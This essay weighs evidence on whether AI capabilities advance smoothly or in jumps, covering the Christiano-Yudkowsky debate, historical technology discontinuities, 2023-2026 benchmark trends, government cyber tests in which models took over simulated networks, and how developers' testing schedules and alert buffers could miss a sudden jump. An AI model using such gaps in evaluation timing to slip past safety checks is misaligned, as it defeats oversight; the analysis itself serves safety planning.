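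Christiano gives one reason, competition. He predicts that progress is easier to speed up in areas where people have spent little, and that developers will spend heavily on every important part of AI, so a single company is unlikely to get far ahead with one neglected idea. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. Christiano suspects that progress in Go would look much smoother if we accounted for how much more DeepMind spent than earlier developers, but he says he hasn't checked in detail.

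Christiano's reply is weakest where it moves from general usefulness to particular abilities. He says himself that traits nobody is optimizing can change very quickly. Some dangerous abilities may be traits of this kind, much as citrate use was in bacteria selected mainly for growth on glucose. AI's value to customers could therefore rise smoothly while an ability that developers neither wanted nor measured jumped.

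The two men found few testable disagreements. One was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives this a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had written that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

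But he had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in AI theorem proving. The medals did not require a jump, either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

Part of the dispute is about what an observer can know at the time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with their progress measures, which they could build only after analyzing the finished network.

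### What culture explains

Ngo doubts both halves of Christiano's argument. Perhaps culture was of little use to apes until their other abilities were nearly human. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$ and teaches it to one other. Counting the inventor, the average number of people who have the skill before someone gets it wrong is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles this number from 10 to 20, and raising it to 0.99 gives 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. But the number only doubles each time the error rate, $1-p$, halves, so this alone doesn't produce a jump. There would be a jump if, for instance, skills accumulated only when they survived long enough for someone to improve them.

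Ngo thinks developers can also overlook simple ideas for a long time, as AI researchers did when they turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. If a new idea works better with more compute, finding it late makes the jump larger, because more compute is available by then. Developers may also train for tasks that are easy to measure instead of the abilities they want. Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement.

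An overlooked idea doesn't have to cause a jump in usefulness, though. Ngo points out that people can fill in for whatever an AI system can't do, so it can be valuable before it can do a whole job. An animal, by contrast, has to be good enough at everything to survive. Human help should smooth AI's economic impact for as long as people work alongside it, but this offers less reassurance about systems that work alone. Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that examining it moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

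In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical burst of general ability in AI that safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope argues that the human leap came from overcoming a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Most animals learn throughout their lives but pass on almost none of what they learn to the next generation, only their genes. Culture allowed humans to pass on much more of their learning.

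Pope makes a rough estimate of how much faster culture accumulates information than genes do. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster. AI developers already put most of their compute into one long training run instead of billions of short runs whose results they discard, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning that a simple change could preserve.

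The dates support a large role for culture. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Someone who tested individual humans 100,000 years ago would have found brains much like ours but few signs of what people would later achieve. If this is the right precedent, tests of a single AI system could miss what many systems achieve by building on each other's work.

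The bottleneck is also the weakest part of Pope's argument. Many young animals also learn by imitating their parents, and researchers don't know why only humans pass on so much more. If the cause was a particular invention, such as language with grammar, then the leap depended on finding the right idea as well as on passing on more information. AI developers could suddenly find a comparable idea. Pope accepts that AI could take off quickly if it did AI research or improved its own training data.

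*A lens on the sharp left turn* connects Pope's argument with a suggestion by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who imagines a designer who sets up humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years. In this version, the danger comes from letting a system learn for a long time without supervision, whether or not any learning is lost between generations.

Human evolution shows that an optimizer can produce a breakout in general ability, but a single case can't show how often this happens. It also isn't a random sample, because humans are both the case and the ones studying it. To estimate how common jumps are, we need a larger set of cases.

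### Thirty-eight technological trends

AI Impacts collected cases of sudden progress from the history of technology. Its researchers began with inventions that people associate with such progress. They drew on their own knowledge, searched online and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they chose one or more measures with historical data, fitted a linear or exponential trend to the earlier points, and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new point was. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure from it convincing.

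Of the 38 trends examined across 21 areas, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Only ten events caused a robust discontinuity of more than a hundred years.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic is one of the ten, and its cause is fairly clear. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919 in a converted bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record and 351 years ahead of the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged only around 1909. Planes got gradually faster over the next sixteen years, but none of this speed counted toward the transatlantic record until they could fly the roughly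 1,600 miles across, so the record then jumped all at once.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, when the speed of sending a weapon across the ocean jumped by about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. A missile that coasts most of the way has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to get across, while the fastest planes on this measure flew at about 288 knots. The jump could not be predicted from past crossing speeds alone, but Grace concludes that someone who watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted it.

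Chess programs improved much more smoothly. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped ten years ahead of its trend. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, put it four years ahead. Particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also improved without a ten-year jump.

### Jumps in what people measure

A large jump in one measure can leave what people want almost unchanged. These four events all count as robust discontinuities of more than a century:

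| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | What did not clearly jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 | Speed of messages over about 1,400 words, which a ship carried faster |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 | Profit, since the ship lost money for years |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon of World War I | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Military value, since it could reliably hit only a city-sized target |
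| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | Energy per dollar |

The last row covers the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their analogy. Explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight, a further 11 doublings. Crossing this physical threshold had enormous consequences, even though explosive power may not have become cheaper.

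AI Impacts also found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product does its main job. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve. But six trends is a very small sample. Even if 30 percent of all such trends had large jumps, a sample of six would contain none about 12 percent of the time.

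The size of a jump can also depend on the curve that analysts fit. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if the same curve applies to all ships, the jump shrinks to 11 to 13 years. Missing records can also create apparent jumps, as gaps in the fossil record do. Two early cotton gins each appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, possibly because nobody recorded the machines in between.

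### From precedents to a prior

Because AI Impacts searched for sudden progress, the trends it studied probably contain more jumps than randomly chosen trends would. The group therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers covered only short periods of some trends and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figures too low.

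Even taken at face value, the figures give different probabilities for AI depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which implies a 1 percent chance over a decade. They also made up 1.4 percent of new data points. If an AI measure gets twenty new data points in a decade, and each has that chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one is about 25 percent. Both estimates rely on questionable assumptions. The first applies to AI a rate averaged over a history that includes millennia in which technology hardly changed, and the second assumes that frequent AI releases are like rare historical records.

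AI also differs from most of these technologies in ways that push the estimate in opposite directions. If Christiano is right, heavy investment should make progress smoother. Ngo thinks rapidly growing compute could make it less smooth, and suggests comparing AI with fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing. AI Impacts didn't choose its cases with that comparison in mind.

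The technological record gives a stronger reason to expect rapid progress after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough, put the record working temperature 140 years ahead of trend. The record then began to rise by 5.7 degrees Celsius a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, developers shouldn't return to their old forecasts after a surprising release.

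AI Impacts' scale is too coarse to rule out the jumps that matter for warning time. A release nine years ahead of trend would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, and chess looks smooth on this scale even though it departed from its trend by four years. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four years of progress is 56 points, almost three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

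## Jumps in frontier model releases, 2023 to 2026

AI Impacts designed its ten-year cutoff for technologies such as ships and explosives, which often went decades without a new record. AI developers set new records every few months, so a lead of even half a year over the trend would be large. For leads this short, the choice of scale, the difficulty of the tests and the release dates can each create an apparent jump or hide a real one.

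### Two ways to measure progress

The ECI rests on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$, and each test $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a steepness $a_j$. The expected score is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Here are the expected scores on two imaginary tests, both with a steepness of 0.3:

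| Ability | Easier test (difficulty 130) | Harder test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 140 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 5% |
| 160 | 99.99% | 50% |
| 170 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the score on the easier test jumps early and then levels off near its maximum, while the score on the harder test stays near zero and jumps later. An index can track the whole rise in ability if it always includes some tests of suitable difficulty.

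The formula reaches 100 percent only at infinite ability, so analysts have to replace perfect scores with a slightly lower number. Their choice can greatly change the ability estimate. On the harder test, 99 percent corresponds to an ability of 175 and 99.9 percent to 183. Including other tests reduces the effect on the combined estimate, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice still affects the index.

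Index makers also replace tests that have become too easy, which can itself move scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, dropped the science exam GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had reached its ceiling. It had delayed such changes during several major launches to keep its index stable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a software task AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates:

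$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so every doubling counts as the same gain. On a linear scale, steady doubling looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, which is easy to mistake for a breakout. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* cites a finding that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. This raised growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold a year, but on the logarithmic scale it only makes an already rising line steeper.

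### The shift to reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best described progress since 2023:

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Separate lines for models with and without reasoning | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| A line that may bend once | At most one change of rate |
| A line with a logarithmic term | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
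| Quadratic | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | An infinite score at a finite date |

The test compared how well the curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

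On three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of math tests), the pair of separate lines did best overall. The one-off gain and steeper trend mentioned earlier are based on this result. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which used WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

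WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much in areas where answers are harder to check.

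Epoch AI fitted two lines to ECI data in September 2026, a reasoning line that rises 14 points a year and another that rises 6. We can use them to separate the jump from the acceleration. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year. If we extend both lines to November 2026, the gap grows to almost 22 points, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the steeper slope. The jump was real but modest, and forecasts that included it but not the steeper slope would soon have been far too low.

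### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scores therefore aren't interchangeable with the public ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes that model's tests, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier models and found that scores rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or roughly five months of progress at that rate.

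Anthropic also estimated how much faster its models were improving, but the estimate depended on where it placed the break in the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

The second factor is so large mainly because the two models came out close together. If Opus 4.6 had been exactly on the old line, Mythos Preview would have scored about 8.1 points higher 61 days later, a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24. Because a later release date can halve the apparent acceleration without any change in the model, the distance above the line is a better measure of a single jump than the slope between two consecutive releases.

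Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers rather than to help from AI, but gave no details. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal variation. Whatever lifted Mythos Preview had therefore not lifted Anthropic's next public model by the same amount, though the release of a weaker model doesn't show that the frontier had fallen back. We would expect this pattern if Mythos Preview was a larger and more expensive kind of model, as some outside observers suspect.

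### One company's trend and the industry's

One model isn't enough to show whether a jump also began a faster trend. By November 2026, METR had published a graph of Anthropic's index that included unreleased models and a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different groups of models and trend lines. The evidence counted against a jump with no change in slope, but a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. A single steep line fitted through both the jump and the faster trend will overestimate how fast progress continues after the jump.

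nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that continued into 2026, gives another reason for caution. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. OpenAI led the industry after the first change and Anthropic caught up after the second, so the industry's frontier did not double its speed twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change was the arrival of large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's, while others attribute it to AI agents that help write code.

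Epoch AI's public scores support the claim that Anthropic's progress sped up late. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though these rates depend on the choice of endpoints. The public frontier stayed close to its trend, with GPT-5.5 Pro 1.6 points above it in April 2026 and Fable 5 half a point above it in June. The September data don't include Mythos Preview, so the publicly available frontier looked smoother than the one inside the companies.

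### How far ahead was Mythos in hacking?

When a model's general capability jumps, a dangerous capability can jump by more or less. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index of cyber capability. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released sixteen days later, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

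Other evidence made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the two similar. According to Epoch AI, results differed partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version organizations received in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, which hid the gap until harder benchmarks appeared.

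The apparent size of a jump also depends on how the test is scored. AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. If only finished attacks count, the best score rose from 0 to 30 percent. But Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, so with partial credit the score rose from 50 to 69 percent.

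It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was a jump in finding unknown weaknesses. In April, the 21 organizations that Epoch AI examined reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they reported 262 percent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase could come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

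The number of months a model appears to be ahead also depends on the trend it is compared with. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models can handle from 8 months to 4.7. A model that can handle tasks twice as long as the trend predicts is 8 months ahead by the first estimate and 4.7 months ahead by the second.

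### New records in autumn 2026

After Fable 5 in June, the public ECI frontier had no new record until at least mid-August. Several new records then followed, though those two months alone might have suggested a plateau. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

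Epoch AI's September line implies a score of about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that range and about five months ahead of the line, much like Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own scale. That alone isn't very surprising. If each new record has a 5 percent chance of landing above the range, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one of the next five will. Bogaart and colleagues also call the score "just one data point".

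A model's measured score can change by several points even when the model doesn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points lower than the November figure. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress. A new statistical method may account for part of it, since Bogaart and colleagues report that the method changed scores for strong models by about one point on average.

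Astra's lead also depended on the subject. Lee reports a record score of 170 for Astra in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A record score on the index also does not necessarily mean that a model has crossed a practical threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for an employee.

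### From no successes to every run

The most abrupt result came in December 2026. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI built harder simulated networks with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

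Taking over a network requires every step in a chain to succeed, so the exact-match effect described earlier could have exaggerated the change. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs, its twelve failures are compatible with a rate as high as 22 percent. If the attack has 30 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 95.1 to 99.2 percent would be enough to raise the overall success rate from 22 to 78 percent.

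The jump could therefore come from a rise of only four percentage points in per-step reliability. But the failure rate per step would still have fallen about sixfold, a factor that is nearly the same for any large number of steps. All-or-nothing scoring makes the change look sharper, but the change still requires a substantial underlying improvement. The steps may also not be independent. If GPT-5.6 Sol always failed at the same step, a single missing skill could have held it back.

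Tests that separate tasks by difficulty also show a large improvement, though a less uniform one. The security company behind Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks. OpenAI tested both models on turning known weaknesses into working attacks, using ExploitBench and ExploitGym:

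| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already partly successful on six of these eight tests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 to 4.5 times as high on them. Scores on the elite level are still at the floor, and scores on ExploitBench have reached the ceiling, so that test can't show further progress. Lee puts the two models only four points apart on general capability, which is equivalent to three to four months of progress. A moderate overall gain thus came with a complete reversal on one dangerous task.

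A setup error also gave the models more initial access to Zero Energy than AISI had intended. This makes the result weaker evidence that they could break into such a network from outside. The extra access explains the difference between the models only if GPT-5.6 Sol lacked it or the Astra models could use it better. EconoTimes calls GPT-5.6 Sol the control model, which suggests the conditions were meant to match. There were no active defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what the public versions would do.

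There is also no evidence of a plateau on this network. AISI built it after April, and the published comparison includes only one earlier model, which OpenAI released in July. A plateau would have shown up as a long series of failures by successively better models, but here only one model failed before two others succeeded.

### Is AI history a case of punctuated equilibrium?

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, by Mark Baciak, Thomas Cellucci and Deanna Falkowski, makes the broadest version of the claim that AI progresses through long stasis and sudden change. It divides the years since 1943 into five eras. It then divides the current era, which began with the transformer in 2017, into four periods separated by GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model.

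These events involved different kinds of change. According to the paper, ChatGPT was mainly a new way to use an existing type of model, and the sudden rise was in its number of users. DeepSeek's R1, another of the paper's turning points, was released in January 2025 and matched an existing OpenAI model at a fraction of the cost. Neither was a breakout in what the best AI systems could do. Even the ECI evidence shows an acceleration from one steady rise to a faster one, with no plateau before it.

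The paper does offer a formal test. Let $p_i$ be the share of deployed AI systems that use configuration $i$. A transition occurs when the diversity of these systems,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

rises faster than some critical rate. But the paper gives no value for this rate and leaves the measurements to future work, so nobody can yet use the test to confirm or reject a boundary.

The test could also miss some of the changes it is supposed to detect. If a system with 90 percent of the market trades places with one that has 10 percent, $H$ rises from 0.33 to 0.69 as their shares become equal, then falls back to 0.33. If a single new system displaces 20 equally common older ones, $H$ rises only from 3.00 to 3.04 before it falls to zero, so the test could easily detect nothing even though the market has changed completely.

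Some of the paper's own evidence points toward gradual change. It cites data from Anthropic on how long its coding agent works without human intervention. Among the longest sessions, this time rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. A companion paper, *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026), acknowledges that its eras were defined in retrospect and that their boundaries involve judgment. Anyone who first chooses the most important events and then calls the time between them stasis will find punctuated equilibrium in almost any history. A fair test would define the measure and the size of a jump in advance, as AI Impacts did, and count how often progress stayed flat.

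### Plateaus in training or other causes?

No published explanation traces any of these jumps to a plateau in training. To show that a plateau was the cause, a developer would have to test many snapshots from one training run and find that the ability stayed flat and then rose abruptly. Comparing finished models can't show this, because they usually differ in size, data and training method as well as in how long they were trained.

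The reasoning shift has a better-supported but incomplete explanation. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out intermediate reasoning, and gave them more compute while answering. The timing is consistent with a new method causing the shift, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A new method can cause a jump even if every training run improves smoothly, much as airplanes abruptly raised the transatlantic speed record although airplanes themselves improved gradually.

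The causes of the cyber jumps are less clear. According to The Decoder, AISI sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, not of specific training. These abilities could combine gradually until a model can complete a whole attack, or a model could gain the last skill it needs. The published scores are compatible with both explanations.

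The two versions of Mythos Preview come closest to a test of whether capability jumps during training. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. Two versions are not enough to tell whether the improvement was gradual or sudden, but researchers could find out by running the same cyber tests on the snapshots between them.

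## When developers test for dangerous capabilities

Tests on snapshots could show whether a capability jumps during training, but the developer decides whether anyone runs them. Most large developers have published a safety framework, which describes which dangerous capabilities they look for, when they test for them and how they respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the features these frameworks share. The schedules differ between developers and have changed a lot since 2023.

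### How thresholds, alerts and schedules fit together

One capability threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with weak security. Safeguards take time to build, so Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that would raise an alert before a model reached the threshold. The gap in capability between the alert and the threshold is the safety buffer.

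The testing schedule determines how large this buffer has to be. If a model can improve between two tests by more than the buffer, it can be below the alert level at one test and above the threshold at the next. A developer that tests rarely therefore needs a large buffer, and will get more alerts about models that are still far from dangerous.

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to leave an equally large buffer between the alert and the threshold. For example, if a model would reach the threshold at 600 units of effective compute, the alert had to go off by 100 units. If the alert came before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's development or release, or take other steps such as adding more precise tests.

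Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation. If a new training method halves the computation needed to reach a given loss, a training run that uses this method and three times as much computation as the last run has six times the effective compute. A footnote in the original edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes effective compute as a measure of performance that combines model size, data, algorithms and compute. The footnote estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with increasing model size and data in equal proportion, since training compute is roughly proportional to their product and the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

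The measure has the same weakness as the average loss, which can improve smoothly while a particular skill jumps. It also misses much of what developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which is a good reason to add a time limit.

### The first schedules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began by defining their testing intervals in terms of effective compute. The last column shows how long each interval would last if compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Better algorithms would shorten all three intervals.

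| Developer | First framework | Rise in effective compute between tests | Other reason to test | Time at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times | Every three months | 10 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning | 13 months |

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary written at the time, the company would test its models at least once per doubling of effective compute, after fine-tuning them for dangerous capabilities.

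*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that OpenAI's shorter interval between tests was wiser than Anthropic's. Its main evidence, from Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, was that in-context learning had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It concluded that a model's risk could plausibly change over a threefold increase or less.

In Olsson and colleagues' models, the change took only about a doubling of training compute, so all of it could have happened between two tests even on OpenAI's schedule. But it came so early in training that it is weak evidence of how quickly a frontier model could become able to take over a network.

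### From intervals to events

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's compute interval with tests tied to deployments. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. A doubling of compute was therefore no longer a good guide to when to test for new capabilities.

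OpenAI now tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that its existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents for internal use, and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It runs automated tests first and, if the results are unclear, can order a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. It tests a snapshot during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so catching such a risk early depends on accurate forecasts.

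Google made a similar change. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, it carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk cases such as a small group of trusted testers. A later version of the model gets another full assessment only if two conditions hold:

- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
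- Google believes that this could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check for such changes, Google examines various snapshots of a model at the end of a round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. Google considers the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may also run light versions of its early warning tests.

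Google still defines its alerts as signs that a model may reach a threshold before the next full assessment. In 2024, the next assessment came after at most a sixfold increase in effective compute, so the company knew how much progress the buffer had to cover. Without a fixed interval, it has to estimate that amount. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, Google can test more often or move its alerts, but this works only if it notices in time.

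Anthropic moved away from its early schedule in stages. In October 2024, it kept the fourfold interval as one reason for a full assessment but doubled the time limit to six months. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and adds analyses between them.

These deadlines apply to reports, though, not to tests. A report published in June may describe tests from April, and a developer may test a new model the week after a report comes out. So a six-month gap between reports doesn't mean six months without testing, and a recent report doesn't show that the developer has tested its newest model.

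### Trigger points in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines events with deadlines. Companies can sign this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They have to choose trigger points, which are moments throughout a model's life when they run lighter tests, such as automated ones. A company can define these points by:

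- time
- training compute
- stage of development
- who has access to the model
- how much compute the model uses while answering
- what the model can act on, such as tools and computer systems

The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. New tools or further post-training could do this. Google's two conditions closely resemble this rule.

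Companies also have to update the risk reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the EU's and California's requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reassess at least every six months whether its reports need updating. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, that deadline applies to the documents rather than to every test.

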